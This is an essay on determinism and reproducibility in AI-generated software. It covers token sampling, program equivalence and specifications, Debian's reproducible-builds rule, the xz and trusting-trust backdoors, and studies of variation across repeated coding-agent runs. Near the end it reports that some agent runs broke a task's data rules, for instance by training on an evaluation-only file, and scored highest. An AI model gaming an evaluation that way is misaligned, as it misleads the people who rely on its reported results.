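# Determinism and reproducibility in AI-generated software, and what they give to oversight

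## From prompt to running program

A process is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and settings are the same. Compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for a processor, are mostly deterministic. Software security relies on this because an outsider can repeat the translation and compare the results. Language models, as people ordinarily use them, are not deterministic, so asking one twice for the same small program may produce two different programs. This matters to people who review, audit or certify code, because models now write a good deal of it. By early 2026, Google and Microsoft had each reported that AI generated 25–30% of their new code (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*).

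### Where a reviewer can look

The chain starts with a prompt, a request in ordinary language. Someone runs a trained model on the prompt (a step called inference) and gets source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler turns the source code into a binary, the machine code that a processor executes. A coding agent writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and writes again, so the model's input soon includes much more than the user's request.

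A reviewer can check different things at each stage from prompt to binary. The prompt is easy to read but hard to interpret precisely. A reviewer can record the model's version and settings, but nobody can tell what program it will produce by reading its weights. Most review happens on source code, because people can read it, test it and reason about it. People can test binaries too, but reading machine code is slow and few reviewers try.

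That leaves a gap between the source code that reviewers read and the binary that users run. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that most users of open-source software never compile it themselves. An audit of the source therefore protects them only if someone can show that the binary was built from it, which a reproducible build makes possible. Under the standard definition, from the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. The check compares cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that for practical purposes match only when the files do. The Linux distribution Debian has made such rebuilding a rule for its packages.

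None of this shows that the source code itself is trustworthy. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) attributes trust in the source to an audit or, more often, to faith in the developers. When a model wrote the source, there is less of a developer to have faith in, so trust has to depend more on the audit.

### How a model writes code

A language model writes code as it writes prose, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a bracket or a stretch of white space, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, describes how each token is chosen. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and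 the process repeats with the longer text.

The formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T):

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service agent has only four possible next tokens, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the top token gets exp(2.5) ≈ 12.18 out of a total of about 19.13, or 0.637. Other temperatures give other odds from the same scores:

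| Temperature | look up order | escalate case | ask to clarify | deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. To sample, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose the draw is 0.70. At temperature 1 the first stretch ends at 0.637, so the draw falls in the second and the agent escalates the case. At temperature 0.5 the first stretch reaches 0.869, so the same draw falls in the first and the agent looks up the order. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

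The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output only looks random. The seed is the number that starts it, and the same seed gives the same draws in the same order. If two copies of a model start from the same text with the same seed, and compute the same probabilities at every step, they add the same token each time and produce the same program, even though they use random sampling.

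The seed fixes only the random draws. The provider may still change the model version, and a web page that an agent reads partway through a run may change too. On a shared server, even the model's scores can shift slightly between runs when every visible setting stays the same.

One changed token can have a large effect on the program, because every later token depends on it. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one with `WHERE status = 'active'` and the other with `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')`. The queries differ by only a few tokens but can return different records.

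### One prompt, two programs

Take the prompt "return the largest number in a list". A model could reasonably answer in Python with this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return max(numbers)
```

or with this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return max(numbers, default=0)
```

Both programs return 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, and they agree on every other non-empty list of numbers. On an empty list, the first program stops with an error and the second returns 0. The error occurs because `max` raises one when the list is empty and the caller has supplied no default, according to Python's official documentation, *Built-in functions*.

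The prompt doesn't specify how to handle an empty list, and human programmers have handled it differently. Rosetta Code's page *Greatest element of a list*, which collects programs for this task in many languages, includes one solution that raises an error for an empty array and another, in ALGOL W, that returns 0. Either can be the better choice, because an error may stop an overnight job over one missing file, while a 0 may be mistaken for a real temperature reading.

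With these two programs it is possible to pull apart four properties that arguments about AI-generated code tend to blur.

Bit-for-bit identity is the strictest standard for calling two programs the same, and the easiest to check. Two files meet it if every bit matches, and a computer can test this by comparing their hashes, without analyzing what the files do. Adding a comment to one copy of a program breaks the identity, even though the program runs exactly as before.

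Behavioural equivalence means that two programs give the same results on every input, even if their code differs. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of build reproducibility, makes the same distinction for binaries, using "semantic reproducibility" for builds that behave identically but differ in their bytes. A hand-written loop that returns 0 for an empty list and otherwise keeps the largest number seen so far is equivalent to the `default=0` program, although they share almost no code. The two programs above are not equivalent, and a single input is enough to prove it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* to define a requirement as ambiguous for code generation when two plausible readings of it call for different outputs on at least one input.

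Proving that two programs *are* equivalent is much harder, because there are infinitely many possible lists. Researchers usually compare programs on a finite set of tests instead. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, define programs as indistinguishable only with respect to a given set of test inputs. If the tests don't include an empty list, the two programs above are indistinguishable under this definition.

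Every programming language has a semantics, the rules that define what each program does when it runs. A compiler preserves meaning if the binary does what those rules prescribe for the source code. If the source returns 0 for an empty list, the binary must too, even if the programmer intended a different result. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves meaning in this sense.

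Language models can also translate code, but without such a proof. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a blog post from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes asking three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three wrote the same obvious line. In C, an integer has a maximum size, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it, whereas Python integers keep growing. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, which seems a little harsh. Because C leaves the result undefined, a larger number doesn't break its rules, and the translation is wrong only if the original programmer was relying on how a particular compiler handled it. The post concedes that an exact translation would require knowing what that programmer expected.

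Correctness against a specification is the property people usually want in the end. Unlike the other three, it requires a statement, separate from the program, of what the program must do.

### Writing down what "largest" means

Such a statement is a formal specification if a machine can reason about it. In the programming language Dafny, programmers write specifications next to the code, and Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. One of its test files, Debian's *maximum.dfy*, specifies the running example. The caller must supply a non-empty list, and the result must be an element of that list, with no other element larger than it.

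Both conditions on the result are necessary. Without the requirement that the result be in the list, a program could pass by returning the sum of the numbers' absolute values, which is never smaller than any of them. If the list were allowed to contain a number larger than the result, a program could just return the first element. Together, the conditions allow only one answer, and the file includes a short lemma stating this, which Dafny proves automatically.

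Both Python programs are correct under this specification. They handle every non-empty list properly, and the specification defines passing an empty list as the caller's mistake. So two programs can both be correct without being equivalent. A reviewer who cares about the empty list has to add that case to the specification, because a proof against the current one won't cover it.

### Repeatable and right

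Determinism is a property of the process that produces a program, and is not on the list of four. A deterministic process can produce a correct or an incorrect program.

A model can respond to a prompt consistently and still be wrong. One task in MBPP, a widely used set of small Python problems, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and strings. When Richter and Papadakis repeatedly gave this task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model always wrote code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests expected the largest whole number. Sampling could have varied the code's text, but its behaviour stayed the same and failed the tests. The model's reading was sensible, since nothing in the prompt singled out whole numbers, and repeating the prompt could not supply that missing requirement. Richter and Papadakis found this kind of steady error on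 more than a tenth of MBPP tasks.

A process can also vary and be right every time. In *FoVeOOS'11 Competition*, Marché solved a 2011 verification challenge that asked for the position of a largest element in a non-empty array. In the array 5, 2, 5, the first and last positions are both correct. A program that chose between them at random could return different positions on different runs and still always meet the specification. Vando makes the same argument about compilers in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*. A compiler that assigned registers, the small storage slots inside a processor, at random would produce a different binary nearly every time. Each binary would still do what the source code prescribes, and programmers would find the compiler as useful as before.

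Vando argues against a common view, which Trail of Bits shares, that determinism is what separates a compiler from a language model. On this narrow point, Vando has the stronger argument. In the C-to-Python test, the three models did not vary at all, so inconsistency was not what was wrong with their answer.

### Proof checkers and the trusted base

A proof can cover every possible list, whereas tests cover only some. A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a proof checker is a small program that accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Finding a proof may take inspiration or a great deal of blind search by a model, but checking one takes neither. Lecture notes from MIT describe Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, as having a small trusted kernel that checks proofs nobody has to trust in advance. De Moura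 (2025), Lean's creator, has told audiences that people who doubt the kernel can export the proof and run another checker on it, or write their own. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself, alongside the reference kernel in C++.

Proofs and checks always leave some things unverified, and these make up the trusted base. For a verified version of the largest-number program, it would include the proof checker, the processor, the compiler (unless somebody has proved that correct too) and the assumption that the specification captures what people wanted. Reproducible builds have a trusted base too. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* warns that if every independent builder uses the same compromised compiler, their binaries can match bit for bit and all contain the same malicious code.

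Suppose an auditor has to sign off on the largest-number program. The source code, the prompt, the name of the model and the seed are on file. The auditor rebuilds the binary from the source, and the hashes match. The auditor then sends the prompt to the model again with the same seed and gets a program that returns 0 where the one on file raises an error. The source on file hasn't changed, and the auditor can still read it, test it and prove things about it. Does an auditor lose anything if nobody can regenerate the code identically?

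## Debian's rule that packages must rebuild bit for bit

The auditor's rebuild of the largest-number program worked because the compiler, unlike the model, gave the same result twice. Compilers do this less reliably than people tend to assume. Debian's volunteers have spent more than twelve years getting tens of thousands of packages to rebuild identically, and in May 2026 they made identical rebuilds a condition for new packages to enter the next release.

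### What the rule blocks

Paul Gevers wrote in *bits from the release team* on 10 May 2026 that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian developers upload packages to a collection called unstable, and migration software moves the ones that pass its checks into testing, the collection that eventually becomes the next stable release. The current testing collection, code-named forky, will become Debian 14. The day before Gevers's message, the migration software had started blocking new packages that Debian's rebuild service could not reproduce, as well as new versions of packages that used to be reproducible and no longer were.

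A package that was already in testing and had never built reproducibly can stay there for now. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to Debian developers that same weekend, Levsen (2026) explained that the release team does not yet treat this failure as a release-critical bug and won't remove these packages automatically. Under Debian's written policy, the wording since 2017 has been only that packages *should* build reproducibly. Levsen expected this to become "must" in 2027, with the release team enforcing it earlier. The It's FOSS headline, *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, therefore slightly overstates the change.

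The rule has exceptions. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) invited maintainers who can't fix a package to file a request explaining why. The team also keeps an allowlist, which in May covered components of the installer, and can disregard results from particular processor types. Levsen called reaching 100% "a political decision and nothing technical", and treated the allowlist as a way to get there gradually.

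By Levsen's figures, 98.3% of forky's architecture-independent packages reproduced. These packages hold files that are the same on every processor, such as scripts and documentation. It's FOSS reported that 23,731 of them reproduced and 414 did not. The share was 97.2% for packages compiled for ordinary 64-bit PCs and about 91% for two less common processor types. In its June report, Reproducible Builds (2026) noted further progress since the announcement. Debian's installer package had reproduced for the first time, and a basic container image of unstable had reached 100% reproducibility.

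The project also runs an older test, whose results page lists 36,485 forky packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible on 64-bit PCs. This percentage measures something different from the newer service's, because the older test builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions to find anything that could make the results differ. The newer service takes the binaries that Debian distributes and tries to recreate them under the original conditions. Gevers acknowledged that some people call this the easy test, but argued that it is the one that matters to users, who want to know whether the binaries they run can be reproduced.

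Reproducing Debian's published packages was difficult at first. *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (Benedetti, Solarin et al., 2025) cites a comparison from late 2024 in which only around 30% of them came out the same when rebuilt, although more than 95% passed the stress test at the time. Even when a package can be rebuilt identically, an outsider may fail to recreate the conditions of a particular build.

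### How an outsider rebuilds a package

To recreate those conditions, the outsider has to know what the original machine had installed. Debian's build machines therefore write a `.buildinfo` file alongside each package, which records the build environment, according to the Debian Wiki. The file lists the exact versions of the compiler and every other package the build could use, the processor type, and the hashes of the finished files.

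A program called rebuilderd repeats the build with the help of several smaller tools. It downloads the source package and the `.buildinfo` file, fetches the package versions listed in that file from an archive of old Debian packages, and installs them in a fresh, isolated system. It builds the package there and compares the hash of the result with that of the copy on Debian's download server. If the hashes match, the published binary is what that source and those tools produce.

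A mismatch shows only that at least one bit differs, so someone has to find the difference. The project's comparison tool, diffoscope, unpacks both copies and any archives inside them until it reaches a difference a person can read, such as a manual page dated Tuesday in one copy and Wednesday in the other. Gevers conceded that for some packages the log shows only a different build ID, a fingerprint of the compiled program. The difference that caused it is in a separate package of debugging data, which the automatic comparison didn't yet cover.

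If only one organization does the rebuilding, everyone else has to trust it. Levsen asked the audience to run rebuilders too: "do you really want to put all your trust in me?" About half a dozen existed for Debian at that point. The June report from Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration in which a user's computer, before installing a package, checks for signed statements from two independent rebuilders that they reproduced it. The installation stops if the package or anything it depends on lacks these statements. An attacker would then have to compromise Debian's build machine and both rebuilders, and make all three produce the same altered file.

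### Why the same source gives different binaries

Levsen's slide on the common causes of failure has "timestamps" on it six times, then build paths, then "all the rest". The project's own list, a set of mock commandments from Reproducible Builds, is fuller. These causes come up most:

| Cause | How it gets into the binary | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into a file or archive | Use the fixed time in `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
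| File order | The operating system lists a folder's files in no guaranteed order | Sort the list first |
| Build path | The compiler records the folder it ran in | Remove or replace the path, or rebuild in the same folder |
| Locale and time zone | Sorting and date formats follow local settings | Set one locale and one time zone for every build |
| Parallelism | Jobs that run side by side finish in varying order | Write their results in a fixed order, or run one job at a time |
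| Random identifiers | A tool makes up an ID for each build | Generate it from a fixed seed |

`SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is a setting that holds a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Midnight UTC at the start of 10 May 2026, for example, is 1778371200. Debian takes the value from the latest entry in the package's changelog, so it stays the same across rebuilds. Tools that support the setting write that time instead of the current time, but other tools still read the clock, as does any code in the package that gets the time directly. Benedetti and colleagues found Ruby packages that put the current second into their own version number, so every build gives a different result.

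With certain optimizations turned on, the GCC compiler writes random identifiers into the files it produces. The fix is to set a seed, as people also do with language models. Reproducible Builds' *Randomness* explains that a programmer can do this with GCC's `-frandom-seed` option, and that the name of the file being compiled usually works as the seed. Setting the seed is enough for a compiler because everything else in the compilation stays the same.

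Almost none of these differences affects how a program runs. They matter because mismatched hashes show that two builds differ, but not whether the cause is a harmless date or a backdoor. If half of all packages mismatched for trivial reasons, nobody would investigate each one, and an attacker's change could go unnoticed.

### Fixing the tools instead of the packages

Debian fixed most of its mismatches one at a time. When volunteers first rebuilt the archive in bulk, in September 2013, 24% of packages reproduced. By May 2026, Levsen counted 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility. Few other projects are that patient, and Benedetti and colleagues studied how much of the work better tools could save.

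They drew a random sample of 4,000 packages from each of six collections of ready-made components that programmers download. For every package, they took the latest source code from GitHub and built it with the collection's standard command. They then used a tool called reprotest to change one condition at a time, such as the clock, the time zone or the default file permissions, and counted a package as reproducible only if no change affected the result. They replaced packages that wouldn't build, about 800 per collection. They left Go out of the main comparison because its packages are only pointers to source code, so there is nothing to rebuild.

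| Collection | As it comes | After changing settings | After also patching the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (Rust) | 100% | | |
| npm (JavaScript) | 100% | | |
| PyPI (Python) | 12.2% | | 98% |
| Maven (Java) | 2.1% | 92.6% | |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Cargo and npm, the top two rows, did better than the rest because their tools write fixed values into every archive, while the others write the current time by default. Most of the Python packages that passed were built with one of two tools that also write fixed values. Most of the remaining Python failures came from file permissions, which a small patch could standardize. A patch could not fix failures caused by custom code that package authors run during the build, which affected 1.6% of Python packages.

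Benedetti and colleagues conclude that the maintainers of packaging tools should change the defaults, because reaching every developer individually is hopeless. Their results support this conclusion. But the study compared builds on a single machine and never checked them against the packages that users download, so, like Debian's stress test, it measured whether packages could be reproduced under test conditions.

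A later study, *No Snake Oil* by Dietrich and colleagues, did make that comparison for Python, using 12,180 popular releases (summarized in the July report from Reproducible Builds, 2026). Only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds made by two automatic systems matched the published files byte for byte. The researchers then wrote rules for discounting harmless differences. Under these rules, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source code matched were equivalent to the published package. This is a sensible compromise where exact matches are rare, but anyone who relies on it has to trust the rules to recognize what is harmless, whereas comparing two hashes requires no judgement. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that PyPI still has no defined way to perform a reproducible build.

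Software also becomes harder to rebuild as it ages. The July report covers a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, in which Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical. Most failures occurred because components had since disappeared from the internet. An auditor who expects to repeat a build in five years should keep copies of everything that went into it.

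### What a mismatch can reveal

An attacker who breaks into a build machine can add malicious code during compilation without changing the source, so reviewers who read the source find nothing. Intruders did this in the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software, and the company then signed the result with its own keys. Customers who checked the signature found it valid, because a signature only shows who released a file. Rebuilding the software on a separate, clean machine would have produced a different binary, but the source was private, so only SolarWinds or someone it had given access could have run that check.

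The same comparison catches a file that someone swaps after the build. In 2018 an attacker took over the account behind the Python package ssh-decorate and uploaded a version that stole users' login credentials. Benedetti and colleagues note that an independent build from the public source would have had a different hash from the uploaded version. Cannon observes that even an inexact rebuild has some value, because the record of the build environment shows whether anyone used a tool that later turned out to be compromised.

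Checking a package by rebuilding it assumes that the rebuilder starts with clean source and clean tools. If an attacker has compromised either, an honest rebuild reproduces the attack. Somebody had already shown in 2024 how to do this through the source. Muto and Suzaki raise this objection in *Attestable Build Chain* and propose recording which files a build reads while it runs. The June report from Reproducible Builds summarizes their paper.

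### The xz backdoor

Many Linux systems load the library of xz, a file compression program, into other software. On some systems, this includes the server that handles remote logins. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz and became one of its maintainers. Early in 2024, this person released two versions with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. The two versions reached Debian's unstable and testing collections. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower.

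The attack had two parts, stored in different places. The malicious code was in the project's public repository, compressed and disguised as damaged files for testing how xz handles bad input. It did nothing until a build script unpacked it and linked it into the library. That script was only in the release archive, the bundle of files that xz's maintainers published for each version and from which Debian builds.

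A Debian rebuild would have started from the same archive, run the same script and put the same backdoor into the library, so the hashes would have matched. Benedetti and colleagues give this as the reason Debian's reproducible-builds effort did not detect the attack. The check worked as designed, because the binary corresponded to the archive Debian treated as the source.

A build from the repository would have lacked the script, so the disguised test files would have stayed inert and the build would have produced a clean library whose hash differed from Debian's. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script sooner, without compiling anything. Debian now has tools for this step. In December, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that the developer Lucas Nussbaum had announced orig-check, a service that tries to regenerate the release archives Debian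 starts from. In March 2026 Nussbaum followed it with debaudit, which, according to a project report reposted at longform.social, checks whether Debian's source packages are faithful to their origins.

It is harder to say whether such a comparison would have stopped the attack in practice. Such release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference was normal, and someone would have had to read the script to see that it was malicious. Benedetti and colleagues report that researchers had the same difficulty when they compared over 2,000 popular Python packages with their repositories and found a wide range of differences, most of them benign.

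No comparison would have flagged the disguised test files, which were in the repository. If Jia Tan had committed the script there too, the repository, the archive and the binary would all have matched, and only a person or program that examined the source and understood what it did could have found the backdoor. Jia Tan presumably left the script out because committing it would have made that discovery more likely.

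### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Attackers can also compromise software through the tools used to build it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use an older binary of the same compiler to build it from source.

Thompson changed a compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and secretly added a second password to it. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another change, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into the new binary. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source. The source was now clean, but the compiler's binary still put the backdoor into every login program it compiled and inserted both changes into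 every new copy of the compiler.

Rebuilding can't expose the trick if all the rebuilders use that binary. In 2005, the American computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a practical way to detect it, called diverse double-compiling. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from somewhere else, which can be slow or old as long as it can compile that code.

The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting binary won't match the suspect binary, even if the suspect is clean, because two compilers turn the same source into different machine code, but it should behave as the source prescribes. The tester then uses this new binary to compile the same source again and compares the output with what the suspect produces from that source. If compilation is deterministic and the suspect is clean, the two outputs must match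 bit for bit, because both compilers should behave identically. If the suspect carries Thompson's trick, its output contains the trick and the other doesn't, so the hashes differ.

The two compilers only have to agree on one input, the compiler's own source, because Thompson's trick has to act there to survive. Nobody has to prove them equivalent. The second compiler could even contain a backdoor of its own, provided that the backdoor doesn't affect this compilation in the same way. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the method to GCC, with Intel's compiler as the second one, and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The method detected the corruption.

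Without determinism the method would fail, since an honest compiler that made random choices would also produce a mismatch. A match shows only that the compiler's binary corresponds to its source. It doesn't show that the source translates programs correctly, which is what the proof behind CompCert establishes for that compiler. Where a trustworthy set of tools comes from in the first place gets little attention. Bressers (2026), in *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, introduced a podcast on this problem by describing challenges that "almost nobody thinks about anymore".

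### When a model wrote the source

A rebuild starts from committed source code, meaning code saved to the project's repository as the version of record. Debian's developers have argued about accepting AI-written contributions, but rebuilderd runs the same steps regardless of who or what wrote the code. The auditor of the largest-number program can therefore still run this check when the model returns a different program the second time, because the rebuild uses the committed version.

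That would change if a build script sent a prompt to a model and compiled whatever came back. Two rebuilders could easily receive different programs, whose hashes wouldn't match. The script would also break at least two of the project's commandments, to keep random values out of the result and to make builds work without a network connection. Developers can avoid these problems by running the model once, committing its output and building from that.

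The commit has to include everything in the release archive, as the xz backdoor showed. A coding agent that prepares a release may well generate build scripts along with the program. If those scripts go into the archive but not the repository, people who review the repository won't see them, and people who rebuild from the archive will reproduce whatever the scripts do.

Levsen warned the developers in Hamburg that insecure software is still insecure even if it builds reproducibly. Either version of the largest-number program would pass Debian's check, and so would a program that returned 7 for every list.

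## Sending a coding model the same prompt many times

To measure how much a model's programs vary, researchers have to start from the prompt, one step earlier than a Debian rebuild does, and send it many times. The resulting programs often differ in their text. Whether they also behave differently depends heavily on the model and the task.

### Five answers from ChatGPT

In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT each of 829 programming problems five times and compared the five Python programs it returned for each. The problems were 164 short exercises from HumanEval, 500 interview and contest questions from APPS, and 165 harder contest problems from CodeContests. The main results are for GPT-3.5, so the numbers are out of date, but later studies still measure variation in much the same way.

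The researchers measured three kinds of similarity. For syntactic similarity, they split each program at white space, then counted how many pieces two programs share in the same order and how many edits it takes to turn one into the other. For structural similarity, they compared syntax trees, which record how a program's statements and expressions nest. For semantic similarity, they ran all five programs on the same tests and compared the outputs, counting two outputs as equal even if both were wrong.

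The largest-number program shows why text and behaviour need separate measurements. By this count, the two versions that disagree on an empty list are only two edits apart. The hand-written loop, which is equivalent to the `default=0` version, is 20 edits away from it:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
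            best = n
    return best
```

Anyone who compared only the text would pick the wrong pair as the close one.

ChatGPT's programs varied a lot on both counts:

| Measure | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text shared with another answer, temperature 1 | 22% | 23% | 42% |
| Problems where the five programs never all agreed on a test, temperature 1 | 75.8% | 51.0% | 47.6% |
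| The same, temperature 0 | 43.6% | 27.4% | 18.3% |

The measure of agreement is strict, because a single program that crashes on every test counts as disagreement even if the other four match. Compared in pairs, the HumanEval programs gave the same output on 67% of tests. Still, on 40% of HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another failed every test, so a user's impression of the model would have depended on which program they happened to get.

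Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make ChatGPT deterministic, because tiny numerical differences between runs can change which token scores highest. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for five programs in a single request at temperature 0, the texts were identical, which suggests that the variation arose between requests. Lowering the temperature also didn't make the programs more correct. On CodeContests, they passed an average of 15% or 16% of tests at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1.

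### Many versions of one correct program

Newer models can write different code for the same prompt without varying in quality. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) mainly studied whether the placement of tests in a prompt affects the code that models write, and ran every experiment at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 distinct programs per experiment, all of them correct. In Rust, for example, ten runs gave six different programs, all of which compiled and passed the 28 tests in the prompt. The programs differed in variable names, comments and code organization.

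This is good evidence that code can vary in its text without getting worse, but it comes from a single task. The models had to write a d-ary heap, a standard data structure that returns the highest-priority item first. A heap has a standard textbook definition, and the tests in the prompt specified some of the remaining details. A vague request for a new feature leaves much more room for programs to differ in behaviour. Passing the same 28 tests also doesn't prove that the six programs are equivalent.

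On the same task, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote the same Python program in all 50 runs. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different Python programs in 50 runs, all of them correct, but only 31 of its 50 Rust programs compiled. So you can't tell much about whether the code works from how much its text varies.

### Long tasks

A coding agent has more chances to diverge between runs, because each command it runs changes what it reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects for an agent to resolve by editing the code. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage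 points apart, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread.

In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file it expected to need and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

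Overall scores hide most of this variation. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average with one of the agent programs. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so its results were mixed on 37.4% of tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar pattern when it repeated one configuration five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet half of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The same effect may explain why most totals in *SWE-NFI* (2026), which measured agents' improvements to qualities such as speed, hardly changed over five runs. A stable average gives a company some reassurance when choosing a model but is of little help to someone reviewing one program.

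Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, instead repeated one task many times. An agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Six agent-model pairings each attempted the task 52 times, and the researchers scored the results on flights the agents had never seen. Scores within a pairing typically varied by more than the difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

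Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file that was only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores in the study, so a team that ran the agent several times and kept the top score could easily have picked a program from a run that broke the rules. Once those runs were removed, the best of three attempts was reliably better than a single attempt. A few runs can therefore help a team get a good program, but finding out which agent is better takes many more.

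The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the size of the difference between them. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical spread they observed, detecting a real improvement of two points on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Few evaluations use that many runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for web applications, repeated its tests of commercial models three times and ran open-source models only once, so it warns readers not to rank models by the smallest gaps. Older results are even harder to check. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five papers had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the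 original results.

### Estimating errors from disagreement

Variation between programs generated from the same prompt can also reveal mistakes when nobody has a correct program to compare against. If two programs give different outputs on the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use this observation to derive a lower bound on a model's error rate in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

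Let E be the probability that a program the model generates gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let I, the incoherence, be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on such an input. Whenever they differ, the first is wrong or the second is. Each is wrong with probability E, so the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed E + E. Therefore

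I ≤ 2E, or equivalently E ≥ I/2.

Nobody needs to know the right answers to measure I. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the prompt to the model ten times and keep all ten programs.
2. Generate about 1,000 inputs by taking a few examples and altering them at random, a technique known as fuzzing.
3. For each input, pick two of the ten programs at random, run both and compare their outputs.
4. Divide the number of disagreements by the number of inputs to estimate I, and halve it to get the lower bound on E.

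Suppose a model writes ten programs to find the largest number in a list, and 50 of the 1,000 test lists are empty. All ten programs agree on the non-empty lists. On an empty list, seven raise an error and three return 0. Counting the error as an output, two random picks disagree on an empty list with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The incoherence is 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.021, so the model's error rate on these inputs is at least half that, 0.0105, or about 1%.

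This holds whichever behaviour the user wanted. If the user wanted an error, the three programs that return 0 are wrong, and the true rate is 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%. If the user wanted 0, the other seven are wrong and the rate is 3.5%. The bound also depends on the inputs, so the estimate would be zero if the fuzzer never produced an empty list.

Valentin and colleagues say their method never raises a false alarm, but their proof assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. The Dafny specification from earlier treats an empty list as the caller's mistake, so under it all ten programs are correct and their disagreement isn't an error. Correct programs can also disagree when they are allowed to return the position of any largest element, so a person still has to judge whether a disagreement matters.

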